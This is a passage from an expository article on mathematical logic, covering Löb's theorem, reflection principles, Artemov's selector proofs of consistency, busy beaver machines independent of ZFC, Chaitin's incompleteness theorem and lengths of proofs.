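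Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then T plus the axiom "not φ" is consistent, so by the second theorem it does not prove its own consistency. The statement that this theory is consistent is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove φ, or "not □φ". So T does not prove "not φ → not □φ", which is the contrapositive of □φ → φ, and therefore does not prove □φ → φ either.

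If T could prove its own soundness, it would prove □φ → φ for every φ. But T proves this implication only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication trivial. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. An AI system that reasons in a fixed theory faces the same obstacle when deciding whether to trust a successor that uses the same theory.

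For each particular number n, however, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n codes such a proof, PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA can verify this by checking n, and the implication again follows. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing this. So PA can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable for each n separately, but it cannot in general prove this for all n at once.

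### Truth

□φ → φ is a separate statement for each φ. This infinite list can't be replaced with the single sentence "everything T proves is true", because the language of T has no formula for "true". Suppose there were a formula True(x) such that T proved "True(the code of φ) if and only if φ" for every φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if not True(the code of L)". T would then prove "L if and only if not L", so T would be inconsistent. This is Tarski's undefinability theorem. A similar argument shows that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic.

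Gödel found a version of this before his incompleteness theorems. In 1930 he was trying to reduce the consistency of a theory of real numbers to that of arithmetic, and realized that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. Since arithmetic can define provability in T, the true statements and the provable ones cannot be the same. If everything T proves is true, some true statement must be unprovable in T. Many philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted the notion of truth, so he worked out a proof that avoids it.

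PA can define truth for statements of limited complexity. For each number n, there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for statements with, roughly speaking, at most n alternations between "there is" and "for every". This avoids the contradiction because the sentence that the diagonal lemma constructs from Trₙ is not one of the statements Trₙ covers.

### Adding trust as an axiom

Someone who accepts PA presumably also believes that PA is consistent, and can add Con(PA) as an axiom. The new theory proves PA's Gödel sentence. It also proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", because if the conjecture had a counterexample, PA could also refute it and would be inconsistent.

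*Reflection principles* are stronger axioms of this kind. *Local reflection* for T adds □φ → φ for every sentence φ. *Uniform reflection* also covers formulas with a blank, adding that for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds.

Uniform reflection can turn a weak theory into a much stronger one. Let E be a theory with just enough induction to reason about proofs. For each number n, E proves "if 0 has property φ, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then n has it", by going from 0 to n one step at a time. E can also prove that it has such a proof for every n. Uniform reflection for E therefore gives this statement for all n at once, which is PA's induction axiom for φ. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy studied this connection in the 1960s. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) explains that restricted reflection principles correspond to fragments of arithmetic.

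PA plus Con(PA) is another consistent theory with recognisable axioms, so it does not prove its own consistency either. We can add a statement of its consistency as a further axiom, then do the same for each new theory. The union of all these theories still has recognisable axioms and still does not prove its own consistency, so we can continue from there. Logicians number the stages with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on.

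Turing studied such progressions in 1939, using local reflection. He proved that for every true universal statement, some progression proves it by stage ω + 1. This does not give us a way round incompleteness, because the proof depends on how the axioms are described. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains that we can recognise the descriptions it uses as describing the intended theory only if we already know that the statement is true.

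A simple version of the trick takes a single step. A program lists the axioms of PA while testing Goldbach's conjecture on 4, 6, 8 and so on, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. PA with the added axiom "the theory listed by this program is consistent" proves Goldbach's conjecture, since a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list and make the listed theory inconsistent. But we have no reason to accept the new axiom unless we already believe the conjecture.

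Turing conjectured that progressions of this kind could prove every true statement of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that they can if they use uniform reflection, but not if they use local reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues determined how many steps are needed. For a true statement with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", a progression of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough, but one of length ωⁿ is not always enough.

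Feferman also found single sequences of stages along which uniform reflection eventually proves all arithmetical truths. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths themselves, so the result has limited value for learning those truths.

### The logic of provability is decidable

An algorithm can decide which general laws of provability PA proves, even though no algorithm can decide which statements PA proves. These laws are formulas built from letters, "not", "→" and □, such as □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that PA proves every arithmetical instance of such a formula exactly when the formula follows from ordinary propositional logic, conditions 1 and 2, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. Logicians call this system GL, after Gödel and Löb.

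GL is decidable because we can test its formulas on finite trees. Each letter is true or false at each node, and □φ is true at a node if φ is true at every node above it. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every node of every finite tree, and for each formula we only need to check trees up to a certain size.

For example, □p → p is not a general law. It fails at a node with nothing above it if p is false there, because □p holds automatically at such a node. The second incompleteness theorem does pass the test. Written with □, it is "if not □(0 = 1), then not □(not □(0 = 1))", where 0 = 1 is false at every node. If the "if" part holds at a node, something lies above that node. The tree is finite, so one of the nodes above has nothing above it. □(0 = 1) holds at that top node, so "not □(0 = 1)" is false there, and "not □(not □(0 = 1))" therefore holds at the first node.

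The letters stand for arbitrary statements, so GL only captures what holds whatever they mean. The algorithm can't determine whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture.

### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories are too weak for the second theorem to apply. Joining two proofs roughly multiplies their code numbers, so the usual argument for condition 2 requires T to prove that any two numbers have a product. Dan Willard constructed theories that do not prove this. They can still express "z is the product of x and y", which is enough to describe proofs.

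*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes theories with an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Such an axiom can be written using the kind of self-reference found in the diagonal lemma. Willard's theories remain consistent with this axiom, but adding one like it to PA would produce a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

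Theories that prove their own consistency are severely restricted. If such a theory proves that any two numbers have a sum, it proves its consistency only for semantic tableaux, a method of proof that lacks the rule "from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ". To prove its consistency for ordinary proofs, it has to give up even the principle that every number has a successor. Pavel Pudlák, Solovay, Edward Nelson, Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed between them that natural theories with this principle cannot prove their ordinary consistency. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives another example, with a different construction.

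Willard's theories assume their own consistency as an axiom, so their one-line proofs of it give no reason to believe it. The theories do show that the second incompleteness theorem needs some assumption about the strength of T.

### Artemov's proposal

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that even PA proves its own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) correctly expresses the consistency of PA. Con(PA) starts with "for every x". Like Q, PA holds in some structures that contain objects besides the whole numbers, and there x ranges over these extra objects too. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), in some such structure an extra object satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", even though it doesn't correspond to any real proof.

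Artemov would instead express consistency as an infinite scheme of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each statement by a calculation. To prove the whole scheme, Artemov requires a *selector proof*, which consists of a program, called the selector, and a proof in PA that for every x the program outputs a PA-proof of statement number x. Artemov's earlier paper *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) notes that both parts are finite and that a machine can check them.

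Artemov's selector takes a derivation d and computes a number n that bounds the complexity of the formulas in d. It then constructs a PA-proof that every line of d is true according to Trₙ. This proof uses the fact that the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, it is not a line of d.

When an early version appeared in 2019, logicians debated it on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought this kind of thing had long been known, and compared it to an unconvincing earlier argument by Michael Detlefsen that relied on Rosser's predicate. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that the argument would need a truth predicate Trₙ with a variable n, which PA does not have. The current version does not need one, because the selector writes the appropriate Trₙ into each proof and PA only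 has to check the resulting text.

A more serious problem is that a selector proof is too easy to find. One such selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector extends that proof to a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this selector always succeeds, and could do so even if PA were inconsistent.

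Artemov recognises this and excludes such "gerrymandered" selectors by also requiring a genuine informal argument for consistency, which the selector then formalises. The result therefore depends on a judgement that no formal test can replace. Artemov replies that the usual view depends on such a judgement too, because it holds that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that the provable statement using Rosser's predicate does not.

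Gadsby does not take sides, but explains what the formal part achieves. If we set aside the demand for an informal argument, T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T itself, the implication is trivial, so T has a selector proof of its own consistency. But PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), because if PA proved the implication, PA plus Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed this limit in 2019.

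Grobner extended Artemov's construction to ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and to many other theories. Given a derivation, Grobner's selector picks out the finitely many axioms it uses, then uses a proof in the theory that these axioms are consistent. Grobner sees this as an intermediate result because one program rules out each derivation of a contradiction, but the theory cannot prove the general statement that there are none. The 2020 survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* went further and credited Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme to some extent.

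The dispute is only about how to interpret the theorems. Artemov's reason for rejecting Con(PA) applies to every universal statement. The usual formalisation of Goldbach's conjecture also starts with "for every x" and ranges over extra objects in some structures, yet mathematicians still regard it as the same conjecture. If we read "every x" as "every whole number", Con(PA) states exactly that PA is consistent. Someone who doubts PA would also learn little from the selector proof. The trivial selector shows that the proof's formal part is no evidence that PA is consistent, and the informal argument uses PA's induction axioms for formulas of unlimited complexity.

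Artemov concludes that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. But a selector handles only one given derivation at a time. A system that relies on proofs it has not yet examined needs □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only when it proves φ.

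## How small can a program be whose behaviour cannot be proved?

By the second incompleteness theorem, one can write a program that runs forever although ZFC cannot prove that it does. The smallest one so far is a Turing machine with 215 states, whose complete description fits into about 525 bytes. It does essentially this:

```
for each string of symbols, shortest first:
    if the string is a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1:
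        stop
```

If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but ZFC doesn't prove this because "this program never stops" is equivalent to Con(ZFC). ZFC doesn't prove that the program stops either, unless it proves a false halting statement.

### Measuring the size of a program

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for testing whether ZFC is consistent, the program above would be one word long. To rule out such tricks, researchers use a very simple kind of Turing machine. Its tape is infinite in both directions, and every square starts as 0. The machine has n states, and its size is the number of states. For each state and each symbol the machine may read, 0 or 1, a table specifies either that the machine stops or what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

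Here is a machine with two states, which starts in state A:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | stop |

This machine stops on its sixth step. There are 6,561 tables with two states. Some of those machines never stop, and none of the others stops later than this one.

The *busy beaver function* BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before stopping. Mathematicians know only its first five values, from BB(1) to BB(5), which are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

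No algorithm computes BB(n) for every n. With such an algorithm, we could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it never stops, which would solve the halting problem. Each value is still a definite whole number, because a finite collection of running times has a maximum.

### Why ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215)

Suppose ZFC is consistent and proves "BB(215) = k" for some specific number k. The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is still running after k steps, and ZFC can prove this because it is a fact about a finite computation. ZFC would then prove that the machine never stops, and hence that ZFC is consistent, which a consistent ZFC cannot do. Nobody could carry out k steps in practice, but the argument only needs the proof to exist.

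The same goes for larger machines. Adding unused states to a machine doesn't change what it does, so BB(n) never decreases as n grows, and the value of BB(300) would also settle whether the 215-state machine halts. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson concludes more generally that any sound theory with recognisable axioms proves only finitely many values of BB. He also credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that adding the true value of BB(215) to PA as an axiom gives a theory that proves ZFC is consistent.

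A record is meaningful only if the machine's table is written out in full. Otherwise we could define M as a one-state machine that stops at once if ZFC is inconsistent and runs forever if it is consistent. ZFC can prove what each of the two possible tables does, but it can't prove which one M has, so it can't prove that M runs forever.

### From 7,910 states to 215

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, presented the first explicit machine of this kind. They expected a direct search through the proofs of ZFC to take too many states, so their machine searches for a counterexample to the logician Harvey Friedman's statement about graphs, which implies that ZFC is consistent. They wrote the search in their own programming language and compiled it into a Turing machine, which at first had about 400,000 states. They reduced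 this to 7,910 mainly by having the machine write a compact program onto its tape and then interpret it.

Stefan O'Rear soon showed that a direct search for a contradiction takes fewer states. His approach also doesn't depend on Friedman's result, which has no published proof. Johannes Riebel, an undergraduate in Augsburg, saved only three more states in 2023, but Aaronson writes in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* that Riebel's thesis was the first careful write-up of O'Rear's result.

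BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history, which its editors pieced together from code repositories, blog posts and chat messages. These are the main steps:

| States | Date | Found by | AI help in finding it | Machine-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | none | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none listed | no |
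| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT | yes, with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT | yes, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | none listed | yes, with Claude |

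The last three have proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The AI systems named in the last column helped write those proofs.

Some of the savings come from searching a simpler theory. Wade's machine leaves out set theory's axiom of regularity. Glazer's uses a theory that seems to have just one axiom template, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. This works as long as ZFC can prove that if the simpler theory is consistent, so is ZFC. A proof in ZFC that the search never ends would then still give a proof of Con(ZFC). The axiom of choice makes no difference here, since ZF and ZFC prove the same statements about which programs stop.

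A smaller machine, with 192 states, appeared on 16 November 2026. It stops exactly if New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. A contributor found it with GPT-6 Astra, according to a wiki entry that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted. The argument behind the machine shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a theory that ZFC proves consistent. ZFC can therefore prove that the machine never stops, so the machine isn't a record for ZFC. PA can't prove that it never stops, because New Foundations is stronger than PA.

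### The proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To show that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, one has to prove that every five-state machine still running at that point never stops. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. An online collaboration called bbchallenge did so in 2024, with a proof in Coq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works.

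There are about 16.7 trillion tables with five states. The proof starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine first reaches it, trying each possibility. If a machine loops forever using only its first entry, one case covers every way of filling in the other nine. The proof also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

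Coq then runs a series of programs called deciders, each of which can recognise certain kinds of machine that stop or never stop. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. For example, if a machine that reads 0 in state A writes 0, moves right and stays in A, the set "state A, with 0 on every square" meets these conditions, because each step leads back into it.

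No decider can work for every machine, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by simply running it.

Coq's logic is stronger than ZFC, but according to BusyBeaverWiki this proof uses nothing that ZFC couldn't formalise, so ZFC can also prove the value of BB(5). If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(215), so the smallest n for which it can't prove the value of BB(n) is somewhere from 6 to 215.

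### Where is the threshold?

In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZFC can't prove the value of BB(20), and that PA can't prove the value of BB(10). One of his reasons was that only a few people had worked on shrinking the machines, and only for a few years. The record has since fallen from 748 states to 215, which supports that reason. These records show how compactly people can write a search for a contradiction, which Aaronson said in 2023 was the only known way to get such a result. ZFC might be unable to settle the behaviour of a much smaller machine for a different reason, and we might be unable to show it.

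In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), Aaronson wondered whether the threshold might even be 7, 8 or 9. Contributors had just proved a vastly larger lower bound for BB(6). The current bound, listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. When a reader asked why large values should make independence more likely, Aaronson replied that he had no idea. The size of BB(6) is indirect evidence at best, because even Q can prove that a machine stops, however long it runs. The values become unprovable because of machines that never stop but can't be proved to run forever.

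Nobody knows the value of BB(6). One obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the probability that it ever stops has more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. But no one has proved that the machine never stops, and Blanchard and colleagues predict, half in jest, that no one will ever prove the value of BB(6).

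This makes Antihydra hard, but it doesn't show that ZFC can't settle it. Other small machines also encode hard problems. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes one with 15 states, based on a conjecture by Paul Erdős. A 25-state machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, so we don't know whether the 744-state machine ever stops. ZFC can't settle the behaviour of the much smaller 215-state machine.

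### Do ordinary programs behave like this?

The 215-state machine shows that a program needn't be large or complicated for ZFC to be unable to prove what it does, but not that such programs are common. A single n-state machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot prove is enough to make the value of BB(n) unprovable.

ZFC settles every machine with five states. With six states, about 33 billion machines remain after the same kind of pruning, and about 1,214 of them were still undecided in September 2025, or roughly one in 27 million. Some of these may be hard to settle rather than impossible. We have no such figures for large programs, and the proportion could well rise with size. But programmers don't choose programs at random. They usually have a reason to expect a program to work, and can try to turn that reason into a proof. The record machines, by contrast, were built to search for a contradiction.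 Even so, anyone who is confident that ZFC is consistent can be equally confident that these machines never stop.

### Chaitin's theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no program much shorter than the string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so for every n, at least one string of n bits cannot be printed by a program shorter than n bits. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program that is more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

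Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that for any sound theory T with recognisable axioms that can express such statements, there is a number L such that T proves "K(x) > L" for no specific string x. The proof uses this program:

```
for each proof in T, shortest first:
    if it proves "K(x) > L" for some specific string x:
        print x
        stop
```

Suppose everything in this program except the number L takes 10,000 bits. If we choose L = 11,000, writing L in binary takes 14 bits, so the program is 10,014 bits long. If T proved "K(x) > 11,000" for any string x, the program would find such a proof and print x. But then K(x) would be at most 10,014, so T would have proved something false. A suitable L always exists, because the number of bits needed to write L grows much more slowly than L.

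*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states that the theorem holds for every consistent T that extends Q. If the program did print x, Q could prove that it did, and T would be inconsistent. An algorithm can compute a suitable L from a description of T, but no algorithm can produce, for every such T, a string whose complexity is above that L.

T may still prove that such strings exist. ZFC can carry out the counting argument, so it proves that almost all long strings have complexity above L, though it can't prove this of any particular one. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that L need not exceed about 100,000 for the usual theories and natural programming languages. If we toss a coin 200,000 times and record the results as zeros and ones, the string almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but ZFC can't prove it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information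 Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a bound of 5,000 for ZFC. A bound of this order seems plausible because the table of the 215-state machine takes only about 4,200 bits.

The theorem is closely related to the busy beaver result. To prove that K(x) > L, we have to rule out every program of at most L bits, including those that never stop. If ZFC could prove the longest running time among those that do stop, we could run all the programs for that long and see which strings they print. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Chaitin's original 1971 paper even measured complexity by the number of states of a Turing machine.

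Proving that K(x) is *small* is much easier, because a short program that prints x is the evidence. An engineer can therefore prove that a file compresses to a given size. The theorem only prevents a proof that no better compression exists when the compressed size is above a certain limit.

Chaitin also argued that a theory's complexity, the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems, measures its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) lists several critics of this view, including Michiel van Lambalgen and Panu Raatikainen, and notes that for any given theory one can choose a programming language that makes the constant zero. Short axioms can also be very strong. For example, Glazer's theory has a single template and is consistent exactly if ZFC is.

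## Does it help to look only for short proofs?

An algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But if proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, far more than any computer could go through.

### How hard is the search?

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

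For the usual theories, the question "does T prove φ in at most n symbols?" is in NP, with the proof as the certificate. This assumes that we write n in unary, as a row of n strokes, so that the input is at least as long as the proof. In decimal, a limit of a billion takes only ten digits, so the time needed just to read a proof of that length could be exponential in the length of the input.

The question is also *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. A typical NP question is whether we can make a formula such as "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" true by choosing true or false for each letter. We can translate this formula into arithmetic as "there are x and y such that (x = 0 or y = 0) and (not x = 0 or not y = 0)". If some choice works, T has a short proof, which puts in 0 for each true letter and 1 for each false one, such as x = 0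 and y = 1 here, and checks the result. If no choice works, T refutes the statement, so a consistent T has no proof of it of any length. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the question is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has no "for every" or "there is".

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how many steps the best possible machine needs in the worst case to find out whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If this number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up axioms. One would choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, quotes the relevant part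 of the letter.

Gödel thought such a machine was entirely possible, partly because other problems had methods exponentially faster than trying every candidate. For example, one can tell whether a number leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by a given prime, without trying the squares one by one. He also saw no way to prove that the search must take more than some fixed multiple of n steps.

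The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that one can see the letter's question as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

Gödel stated the lower bound without proof, and Buss proved it in 1995. The proof resembles the one with program D, but with a time limit. Suppose a machine M always answered correctly in fewer than δn steps, for some small fraction δ. Take a formula F that expresses "M does not accept F within δn steps". If M accepts F, then F is provable and therefore true, so M does not accept it. If M does not accept F, then F is true, and a record of M's run proves it in at most n symbols, so M should have accepted it. To fit the record into n symbols, which is the hard part, Buss divided M's tapes into blocks and its run into short periods. During each period, M stays within two neighbouring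 blocks on each tape, so the record only needs to describe the run at the boundaries between periods.

Buss doubts that Gödel's fast machine exists. He argues that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. The first premise nearly assumes the conclusion, since much of mathematics would not be inherently difficult if a fast algorithm existed, even one that nobody has found yet.

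### How long can the shortest proof be?

For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has no proof of f(m) symbols or fewer, where m is the number of symbols in the theorem. Otherwise, we could decide whether T proves a sentence φ by computing f for the length of φ and checking whether any string up to that limit is a proof of φ. This is impossible because provability in T is undecidable.

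There are only finitely many theorems with m symbols, and each has a shortest proof, so these shortest proofs have a maximum length. Like the busy beaver number BB(m), this maximum is a definite number, but no algorithm computes it for every m.

This doesn't show that any particular theorem needs a long proof. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák (1998) says that showing a theorem like the four colour theorem has no short proof in set theory is a very distant goal. Logicians can prove such lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements or for very weak proof systems.

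### Stronger theories have shorter proofs

In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger theory can shorten proofs enormously. He considered a sequence of theories: PA, second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, a theory with sets of sets of numbers, and so on. He claimed that for every computable function f, some theorem of PA has a proof of k steps in second-order arithmetic but no proof of f(k) or fewer steps in PA. The same holds for each later pair of neighbouring theories.

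Gödel never published a proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the corresponding result for the number of symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim about steps for arithmetic with the usual function symbols + and ×. It also showed that the gap can be unlimited, because there is an infinite family of PA's theorems that can all be proved within some fixed number of steps in second-order arithmetic, but no fixed number is enough for all of them in PA.

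Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof is short and applies to any new axiom A that T does not already prove. Suppose that whenever T plus A proves a theorem of T in k symbols, T itself proves it in at most f(k) symbols, for some computable f. We could then decide what T plus "not A" proves:

1. T plus "not A" proves φ exactly when T proves "A or φ".
2. T plus A proves "A or φ" almost at once, since A is an axiom. We can compute the length k of this proof.
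3. If T proves "A or φ" at all, it therefore does so in at most f(k) symbols, and we can check every string up to that length.

But T plus "not A" is a consistent extension of Q, so it is undecidable. Hence there is no such f.

The theorems whose proofs shrink in this argument are odd, because each has the new axiom as one of its two parts. The result still makes it harder to interpret any future proof that ZFC has no short proof of some famous conjecture. Pudlák points out that adding an axiom as plausible as Con(ZFC) might allow a much shorter proof of the conjecture.

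### Consistency up to n symbols

A theory can prove a limited form of its own consistency. Let Conₙ(T) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n or fewer symbols. If T is consistent, it proves Conₙ(T) for each n by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the length of this proof is exponential in n.

Pudlák found in 1986 that a proof whose length is a fixed power of n is enough. This proof, like Artemov's selector, uses a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity. That definition suffices because a proof of at most n symbols contains only such formulas. For many theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák later reduced the length to a fixed multiple of n.

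Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pudlák in 1986 proved that, for some ε > 0, T needs more than n^ε symbols to prove Conₙ(T). They adapted Gödel's argument, using a sentence φ that is equivalent in T to "φ has no proof of at most m symbols". If φ had such a proof, T could verify this and so refute φ. T would then have a proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, where n is some fixed power of m. T can prove all this, so it can derive φ from Conₙ(T). A very short proof of Conₙ(T) would therefore give a proof of φ within m symbols, which is impossible if T is consistent.

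These statements also give a concrete example of speed-up. Let n be a tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below, which takes only a few symbols to define. PA plus Con(PA) proves Conₙ(PA) almost immediately, because if PA has no proof of a contradiction, it has none of length up to n. PA alone also proves Conₙ(PA), but even its shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

A theory can be consistent up to a limit and still be inconsistent. Rohit Parikh studied theories of this kind in 1971. One such theory adds to PA a new word "small" and three axioms: 0 is small, x + 1 is small whenever x is, and a tower of 2s of height 2¹⁰⁰ is not small. PA's induction axioms do not cover the new word. The theory is inconsistent because we could prove each number small in turn, from 0 up to the tower. Much shorter proofs of the contradiction exist, but Pudlák shows that even the shortest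 takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, or about 10³⁰, so someone who used only proofs that fit on a real computer would never find it.

### Counting lines instead of symbols

A limit on the number of lines is much less useful, because a single line can be arbitrarily long. For proofs of at most k lines, we can list the finitely many possible skeletons, each giving the rule used at each line and the earlier lines it applies to. But we then have to find formulas that fit one of these skeletons, and there are infinitely many candidates.

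Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, showed that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines in the sequent calculus, a standard system of rules for first-order logic. For every listable set of numbers, there are a formula A(x) and a fixed k such that A(n) has a proof of at most k lines exactly when n is in the set. If the set consists of the codes of all programs that stop, k lines are enough to prove A(n) whether program n stops after ten steps or after 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

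Buss's proof encodes whole numbers in the unknown parts of the formulas. Suppose that replacing a with S(a) in an unknown expression must give the same result as writing S in front of the whole expression. Then the expression must be a, S(a), S(S(a)) and so on, which can stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Further conditions express addition and multiplication. Fitting formulas to a skeleton can therefore require solving an arbitrary equation in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich had shown that no algorithm can determine which of these equations have solutions.

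The answer depends on the details of the system. Farmer (1989) proved in *The k-Provability Problem for Gentzen-Style Sequent Systems* that the question is decidable for the same calculus without the cut rule, which allows a proof to use lemmas. Parikh had found a decision procedure for a version of PA that expresses addition and multiplication as relations, so that S is the only function symbol. Finding the missing expressions then reduces to solving problems in Presburger arithmetic.

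### Löb's theorem for bounded searches

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. Here □φ allows proofs of any length, but a real program eventually stops searching. Let □ₖφ mean that T proves φ in at most k symbols. For any particular k and φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ, just as PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each particular n.

The obstacle returns when T has to prove such implications for all limits at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a computable limit f(k). If f grows fast enough and T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

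How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols T needs to verify that a proof of a given length exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length of the proof in practical systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k. The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. Writing down k takes about log k symbols and the rest of the reasoning has a fixed length, so every proof involved fits within the limit once k is large enough.

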